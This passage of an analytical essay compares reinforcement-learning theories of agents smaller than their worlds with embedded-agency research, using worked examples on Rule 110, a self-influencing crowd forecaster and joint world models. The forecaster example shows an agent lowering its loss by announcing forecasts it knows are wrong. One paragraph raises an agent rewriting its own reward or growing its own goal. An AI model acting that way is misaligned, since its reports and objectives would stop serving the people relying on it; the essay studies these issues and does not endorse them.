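Here $X_t$ is the observation at time $t$, and $X_{t+1:T}$ is the sequence of later observations up to time $T$. Forgetting is useful information that the agent had and dropped. Implasticity is useful information in a new observation that the agent failed to take in. The whole 0.21 bits is forgetting for the agent that keeps the latest toss, and implasticity for the agent that keeps the first. Only information that would help with later predictions counts, so an agent can discard the rest without penalty.

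Kumar and colleagues also prefer worlds in which an agent with a complete record of its history would eventually have nothing left to learn. In such a world, the need to keep learning comes from limited capacity. Permuted MNIST does not meet this criterion because even an agent with unlimited memory would have to learn each new arrangement of pixels.

### An experiment with Rule 110

Kumar and colleagues suggest Rule 110, a simpler relative of the Game of Life, as an example of a big world. Its cells form a row, and each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. With an unlimited row, Rule 110 can run any program. An agent that sees only part of the row can't know what will come in from the unseen cells, and those cells matter more the further ahead it predicts.

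Their experiment used a ring of 32 cells, 16 of them visible. A neural network took the visible cells as input and predicted their values up to 16 steps ahead. Each run lasted 100 steps and started from a whole number written in binary, one higher than in the previous run. At the longer prediction distances, doubling the size of the network roughly halved its error, about what would be expected for $k = 1$. Greater depth also raised interactivity in the linear networks of Lewandowski and colleagues.

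But this small version has a compact solution, since an agent that knew the rule and the starting numbers could compute every observation in advance. Under the formal definition, that agent would have no error and need no capacity, because it would only have to track the time, and a clock holds no information about history. The network's improvement with size therefore shows how well training finds a solution, rather than how much any agent must remember. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the 32 cells only stand in for an infinite row and that an agent with unlimited capacity could work out the whole state from its history.

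### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Some networks in the Rule 110 experiment stopped learning although there was more to learn, a failure called loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old knowledge. At longer prediction distances, networks kept learning only if their training rule also pulled the weights back toward their starting values.

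Sutton explains in the interview with Sequoia Capital that ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually uses up the variety they provide. He and his colleagues published an alternative in *Nature*, continual backprop, which trains a network in the usual way but keeps adding new units with random weights. Further training tests whether these units are useful. To prevent forgetting, Sutton would also extend the Alberta Plan's separate step sizes to every weight in the network, so that most weights barely change. He calls forgetting "totally curable", but he expects to spend the next couple of years combining these methods. Javed says they probably can't be applied to an existing model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the start of its training.

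Because of loss of plasticity, an agent that needs to keep learning may fail under ordinary training, whatever its size. Whether an agent needs to keep learning is a separate question. For now, loss of plasticity is a reason to retrain from scratch. In some small experiments, Jeen took agents trained on a poor dataset and trained them further on a better one. After 250,000 training steps, they did no better than agents trained on the better data from scratch. Further training on new experience, collected over 250,000 steps of acting, didn't consistently improve his agents either.

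### How companies update large models

According to Sutton and Javed, large language models usually keep the same weights while people use them. The context changes instead, and it can include stored notes about the user. Javed gives two exceptions, the Tab and Composer models from the coding company Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users of these models and then updates the weights with the whole batch.

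Javed says that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it already knows, and that a large batch avoids this. But few applications have enough users to fill such a batch, and one person can't use the method to teach a private copy of the model something specific. Updating in large batches is continued training, but it is far from the temporal uniformity of the Alberta Plan.

These practices don't show whether large models are too small for their world. A company might update a model because the world has changed, because users have supplied information that nobody had before, or because the model couldn't hold everything useful in the data it already had. Only the last reason supports the big world hypothesis. Even an agent with unlimited capacity would need new information in the other two cases, although it might store that information in memory without changing its weights.

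### Evidence that would favour each side

A better test would use a world like that of Kumar and colleagues, in which a complete record of the past leaves nothing more to learn. Researchers could train agents of increasing size on the same long record, then freeze one copy of each and let the other keep updating its weights. Both copies should have the same memory and computation per step. If the frozen copy's disadvantage shrank toward zero as the agents grew, larger agents would remove the problem. If continued learning cut the error by about the same fraction at every size, Javed and Sutton would be right that growth alone isn't enough.

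Koop's Go contests came close to this test, and the tracker's advantage grew as both programs got larger. But only the tracker simulated games during play, so the two programs didn't have the same computation per step.

Evidence for the platonic view would have to come from agents that act. If networks trained on different robots' experience came to predict the results of actions in the same way, and their predictions held for robot bodies and places absent from the training data, that would be good evidence that one round of training can cover situations an agent has never met. But if the networks became more alike and kept making the same mistakes in new places, their agreement would show only that they had learned from similar data.

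## How far the two lines of work agree

One dispute is whether larger agents could stop learning. Another is whether reinforcement learning researchers have taken up the problems of embedded agency or only its starting point, that agents are smaller than their worlds. Demski and Garrabrant ask what such an agent should believe, including about itself, and a theory can severely limit its agents without addressing that question.

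### Five questions for four theories

The table compares the capacity limits that Kumar and colleagues study, Abel and colleagues' definition of continual learning, hindsight rationality as Bowling and Elelimy define it, and the automaton that Lewandowski and colleagues place inside a grid.

| | Capacity limits | Definition of continual learning | Hindsight rationality | Embedded automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
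| Does it drop realizability? | For the agent, not for the designer | Agents need no hypotheses | Yes | Yes |
| Is the agent inside the environment? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can the environment alter the agent's memory? | Only through observations | Only through the history | Only through the history | Yes, through the input cells |
| Does the agent model itself? | Not required | Not required | Not required | It predicts its own outputs |
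| Who holds the probabilities? | The designer | Whoever specifies the problem | Whoever specifies the problem | Nobody; the agent has a predictor |

Bowling and Elelimy go furthest in dropping realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. They take the big world hypothesis to mean that an agent can't assume any structure in its environment beforehand. Their guarantees therefore compare the agent in hindsight with a set of alternatives, for example by showing that a gambler did nearly as well as if they had always played the best slot machine. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false has a similar guarantee, since its total prediction loss stays close to that of its best hypothesis. Both guarantees are weak if everything in the comparison set performs poorly.

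Kumar and colleagues still assume that the designer's model includes the true environment. Their agent may be far too small to represent its environment, but they measure it against an ideal predictor that uses the designer's probabilities. They also show that a designer who is unsure of some feature of the environment can average over the possibilities and treat the result as a single known environment. Alexei, the video game player in Demski and Garrabrant's example, handles his uncertainty about which game he is playing in the same way. This method misleads the designer, as it does Alexei, if the real environment isn't among the possibilities.

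Abel and colleagues drop a different assumption, that the designer can build the best policy for the environment, and they don't require their agents to hold any hypotheses. Lewandowski and colleagues build the mismatch between agent and environment into their model by making the agent a finite automaton and the environment able to carry out any computation. For example, no finite automaton can check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets has as many closing as opening brackets, but some pattern in the Game of Life can.

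The theories also differ in what can happen to an agent's memory. In the Stanford model, the rule that updates the agent state may be random, so a designer could include a small chance that a weight changes by accident. But that chance can depend only on the agent's state, action and observation. If the agent has no thermometer, the model can't describe a processor that corrupts its memory on hot days. The automaton's memory can be damaged in any way the grid allows, although the theory then counts the cause as an input.

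The Stanford model's treatment of probabilities is the furthest from embedded agency. Kumar and colleagues interpret even the agent's policy as the designer's estimate of how likely the agent is to take each action, and the agent needs no beliefs about itself. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues assigns probabilities to its own actions. Lewandowski and colleagues consider only deterministic grids and need no probabilities, because interactivity depends on program length or, in practice, on the agent's own prediction errors.

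### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Suppose a forecaster announces each morning the probability $p$ that the town square will be crowded that evening. People like company, so a high forecast attracts them, and the actual chance of a crowd is $0.1 + 0.8p$. The forecaster's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome, as in the Stanford theorems.

The only accurate forecast is 0.5. A learner that starts at 0.9 and keeps announcing the frequency it has recently observed will see crowds 82 percent of the time, then 76, then 70, and will drift down to 0.5. Its data keep changing because of its own forecasts. At 0.5 it is accurate, but it could do better by being wrong:

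| Announced probability | Actual chance of a crowd | Prediction error (bits) | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The Stanford objective applies to this case unchanged, because it allows observations to depend on the agent's latest action. The best forecaster announces 0.96 every morning. Announcing 0.04 works equally well, because it keeps people away just as reliably. But Kumar and colleagues prove their prediction theorems for supervised learning, where the agent's predictions don't affect what it observes. They write the expected reward as the ideal predictor's reward minus the agent's prediction error, so reducing the error raises the reward if the agent can't influence the ideal predictor's reward. In this case the agent can, because its forecasts affect how predictable the evenings are, and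 the table shows error and loss moving in opposite directions.

Under the theorems, the 0.10 bits at 0.96 would also count as inferential error, meaning poor use of what the agent knows. If the forecaster corrected this by announcing the true chance of 0.87, its loss would rise to 0.76 bits. Repeating the correction would bring its forecast back to 0.5.

To apply the definition of Abel and colleagues, suppose forecasts are whole percentages from 1 to 99, and take the 99 constant forecasts as the basis. Two of them, 4 and 96, are among the best possible agents, so the problem isn't continual. It might be continual if the town's taste for company rose and fell over the years. The definition determines whether the forecaster can stop learning, but it treats the town's reaction to the forecast as just another feature of the environment.

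Bowling and Elelimy would fault the forecaster that settles at 0.5. The usual regret in online learning holds the outcomes fixed and compares the forecaster with the best constant forecast for them. Half the evenings were crowded, so that forecast is 0.5 and the forecaster has no regret. Hindsight rationality instead compares two futures from the same history, and the town responds to the forecast in both. By this measure, the forecaster has regret for not switching to 0.96, which would have reduced its loss by 0.34 bits an evening.

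This depends on how many evenings the comparison covers. Suppose it covers ten, and people respond to the average of the last 100 forecasts. Ten announcements of 0.96 after a long run of 0.5 would raise the chance of a crowd only to about 0.54. The forecaster would lose more than 2 bits an evening, so the switch would look like a mistake, even though switching permanently would reduce its loss in the long run.

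In a universal-local environment, the town and the forecaster are both patterns in the grid. The announcement leaves through the output cells, the grid carries it to the townspeople, and their response returns through the input cells. This is the most faithful description of the loop, but interactivity doesn't reward accurate forecasts. A forecaster that settled on 0.96 would soon have nothing left to learn except noise, and its interactivity would fall to about zero. Its interactivity would be higher if it varied its announcements so that crowd sizes changed in patterns its predictor could learn.

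In the first three theories, the forecast is an action, so a forecaster can announce 0.96 while another part of it estimates the chance at 0.87 without contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant describe a harder case, in which an agent predicts which button it will press and then presses the other, so the belief itself changes the outcome. A reinforcement learning theorist could write this agent down as a function from histories to actions, observe that it always predicts badly, and choose a better agent to build, but that wouldn't determine what this agent should believe.

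Meulemans and colleagues do address the agent's beliefs. Their agent would assign joint probabilities to its announcements and the crowds, and use them to calculate how likely a crowd is after it announces 0.96. If it had only ever announced 0.5, its experience would not have tested that estimate.

### An agent that watches only itself

In the experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues, the agent observes only its own actions, and its predictor learns to forecast them. If this is self-modelling, reinforcement learning research is now working on one of the central problems of embedded agency.

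Several features support that reading. To improve the policy, the algorithm simulates the agent's next ten actions and how its predictor would learn from them, so it models the agent's learning as well as its behaviour. The policy bases its actions on 1,000 numbers and never sees the predictor's million weights, so the agent is partly hidden from itself. The agent would also lose its reward if it finished predicting itself. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the policy as working against the frozen copy of the predictor and with the copy that keeps learning. The policy resembles Demski and Garrabrant's road builders, who read the map and then build something else, except that the policy gains only if the predictor, its mapmaker, can catch up.

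Nothing in the predictor's data marks the actions as the agent's own. The predictor would make the same forecasts and errors if it were given a recording of another agent's actions. Demski and Garrabrant, by contrast, are concerned with an agent that has to reason about the process that produces its actions, and fit its models of that process and the rest of the world in the same small memory.

The algorithm's simulation also needs memory for exact copies of the policy and the predictor. The researchers' computer supplies this memory, but an embedded agent would have to store the copies in its own cells. Lewandowski and colleagues say the computation grows with the number of simulated steps and with the square of the network's depth. They suggest less demanding approximations, but they don't count the simulation's computation against the agent's capacity.

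The simulated agent is simpler than the real one in that its policy keeps the same weights for all ten steps, while the real policy changes after every step. Keeping the weights fixed prevents an endless regress in which the agent simulates itself simulating itself. An agent with limited memory would need some such shortcut, so this may be the part of the experiment most relevant to embedded agency.

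Self-prediction is a better name than self-modelling for what the experiment shows. The experiment would test self-modelling if the agent also had to predict an outside world and fit its simulations of itself and that world into one limited memory.

### Endless learning as a strength and as a fault

Besides the premise about size, the two lines of work share a connection to general reinforcement learning, the theory that Marcus Hutter and others developed. Abel and colleagues credit it for the emphasis on histories in their definition. Demski and Garrabrant use Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, as their model of an agent outside its world. Lewandowski and colleagues measure behaviour by program length, which AIXI uses to weight its hypotheses.

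Researchers in both lines also describe agents that never settle, but they evaluate them differently. Demski and Garrabrant use a Bayesian agent that keeps switching between two false theories of a fair coin to illustrate what goes wrong without realizability. Sutton and his colleagues consider an agent that keeps changing its estimate in the Black and White problem, Koop's Half-Moon World, to be doing the best it can with one number.

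Suppose a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time for 1,000 tosses and then 25 percent of the time for the next 1,000. A Bayesian agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin always has the first bias or that it always has the second. After the first 1,000 tosses, the agent favours the first hypothesis by about $3^{500}$ to one, and it needs about 1,000 more tosses to reverse that preference. For almost all of that time, it loses about 0.8 bits per toss compared with someone who knows the current bias. A tracker with a constant step size of 0.1 moves its estimate most of the way to the new bias within 30 tosses, and afterwards loses a few hundredths of a bit per toss to noise.

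With a fair coin, neither agent does as well as one that always predicts 0.5. Never settling on a fixed prediction improves accuracy when recent experience is a good guide to what comes next, and otherwise reduces it. Each line of work therefore has something useful for the other. Sutton's methods for learning a step size could help a reasoner whose hypotheses are all false, and the fair coin example shows that an agent can keep learning forever because it lacks the right hypothesis.

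Meulemans and colleagues approach changing environments from the embedded agency side. They object that standard reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, although any environment containing other learning agents will change. Their agent predicts how the others will change, whereas a tracker adjusts only afterward. Kumar and colleagues also say that an agent can gain by predicting change, so the two groups differ in emphasis. But this prediction takes capacity, which Meulemans and colleagues assume their agent has.

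### What the reward takes for granted

Despite this agreement, most of the reinforcement learning theories keep the features that Demski and Garrabrant want to question, including the reward. Kumar and colleagues use the reward to express the designer's preferences. Bowling and Elelimy assume that the agent's goal satisfies axioms that allow a reward function to represent it. Abel and colleagues say that the reward could come from a function inside the agent or arrive as part of each observation, and that the choice makes no difference to their framing.

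If an embedded agent's reward function is stored in its own memory, the agent might rewrite it, or an accident might change it. This is part of the problem that Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation. An agent that never stops learning becomes a slightly different agent after every update, so continual learners should face this problem more often than agents that stop. It can't arise in the four theories, because the objective is part of the learning problem's definition and no update can change it. The theories also don't address the danger that part of the agent might develop its own goal.

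Both lines of work also still rely on an outside evaluator. Demski and Garrabrant object to Orseau and Ring's approach because an embedded agent can't step outside its universe to work out how to think. The same objection applies to the Stanford theory, in which the designer optimises the agent's rules, and to the definition of continual learning, in which a designer searches a set of agents for the best one. It applies less to hindsight rationality, because an agent that acts randomly enough can estimate its regret from its own experience, without anyone needing to know the environment. But the researcher still chooses the alternatives against which regret is measured.

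Lewandowski and colleagues remove the separation between agent and environment, but the condition on the input cells restores a clean interface between them. Their setup gives a reason for the agent's limits, so a designer doesn't have to supply one. However, they don't say how the agent should reason about a world that contains it, and their objective doesn't require the agent to do so.

The first three theories therefore probably agree with embedded agency only shallowly. They share a premise and some mathematics with it, and Bowling and Elelimy also share Demski and Garrabrant's doubts about realizability. The automaton also shares embedded agency's physical picture, but it leaves open most of Demski and Garrabrant's questions about belief and choice.

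### Who cites whom

Lewandowski and colleagues cite Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* when noting that researchers usually leave the embedded nature of agents out of their problem formulations. They suggest that embedded agency can be a natural way to formalise the big world hypothesis. They also cite Orseau and Ring. Neither Abel and colleagues' definition paper nor Bowling and Elelimy's paper cites *Embedded Agency*.

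Hutter's work is the more common link. Abel and colleagues cite it, and so do Kumar and colleagues, who use it to support their general interface between agent and environment. Abel and colleagues also thank Elliot Catt for conversations that inspired them, and Catt led the 2023 work on a self-predicting version of AIXI that Meulemans and colleagues extend.

Citations can't show that one group's ideas changed another's theorems. Lewandowski and colleagues use embedded agency mainly to motivate their setting. Their proofs rely on the theory of computation and on algorithmic complexity, and use nothing from Demski and Garrabrant's analysis of decisions or self-reference.

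### A joint model of agent and environment

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, August 2026) draws on both lines of work, citing Demski and Garrabrant, Meulemans and colleagues, and Lewandowski and colleagues. The five researchers thank Scott Garrabrant for discussions and feedback, which shows contact between the groups but not that he endorses the result.

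Baltieri and colleagues distinguish three things a world model could describe. A model of the environment predicts observations for any actions the agent might take. A model of the agent predicts its actions for any observations it might receive. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that this agent and this environment will actually produce together. Baltieri and colleagues say that embedded agency inspired the joint model.

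For each of the three models, histories that lead to the same predictions form a group called a causal state. The number of causal states measures how much a perfect predictor must remember, and it can differ greatly between the models. In one example, the environment hides one bit. One action redraws the bit at random, and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit.

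Suppose the reading is right 80 percent of the time. After one reading of 1, the chance that the bit is 1 is 0.8. If the agent leaves the bit alone, a second reading of 1 raises the chance to 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.985. Each further reading of 1 raises it again, so the chance can take infinitely many values, and a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many causal states. But suppose the agent is a controller with three memory states that always redraws the bit after leaving it alone once or twice. Long runs of readings between redraws then never occur, and the joint model needs only five causal states.

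The environment thus looks infinitely complex when every possible action is considered, but simple when only this agent's actions are. The big world hypothesis concerns the size of the world relative to the agent, and the example suggests that the relevant size may depend on the agent's behaviour. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that a compact model learned from an agent's experience may describe the agent and environment together, rather than how the environment would respond to other actions.

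Their main theorem concerns a model of the environment restricted to the actions the agent might take. The joint model completely determines this restricted model. For any other action, the restricted model returns a failure symbol, because the joint process gives no prediction there. In the example, the restricted model has five ordinary states and one failure state.

The failure symbol marks the gap that Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with two bills, where an agent that is certain to take the \$10 can't calculate what would happen if it took the \$5. The forecaster in the town has the same problem if it always announces 0.5, because a joint model of its experience then contains nothing about evenings after an announcement of 0.96. Baltieri and colleagues show exactly where such predictions are missing, but an agent that wants to compare its options still has to try the other action or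 guess.

The framework has limits as an account of small agents. Baltieri and colleagues consider only stationary processes, whose statistics stay the same over time. This excludes an agent that starts out ignorant and gradually learns. The probabilities are those of whoever describes the whole process, as in the Stanford theory, and nothing limits the size of the models. The controller in the example has three memory states, too few to record which of the five joint states the process is in. The controller doesn't need to record this, because the joint model describes it from outside. Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent would have to hold such a model in its own memory, and three states are too few for this one.
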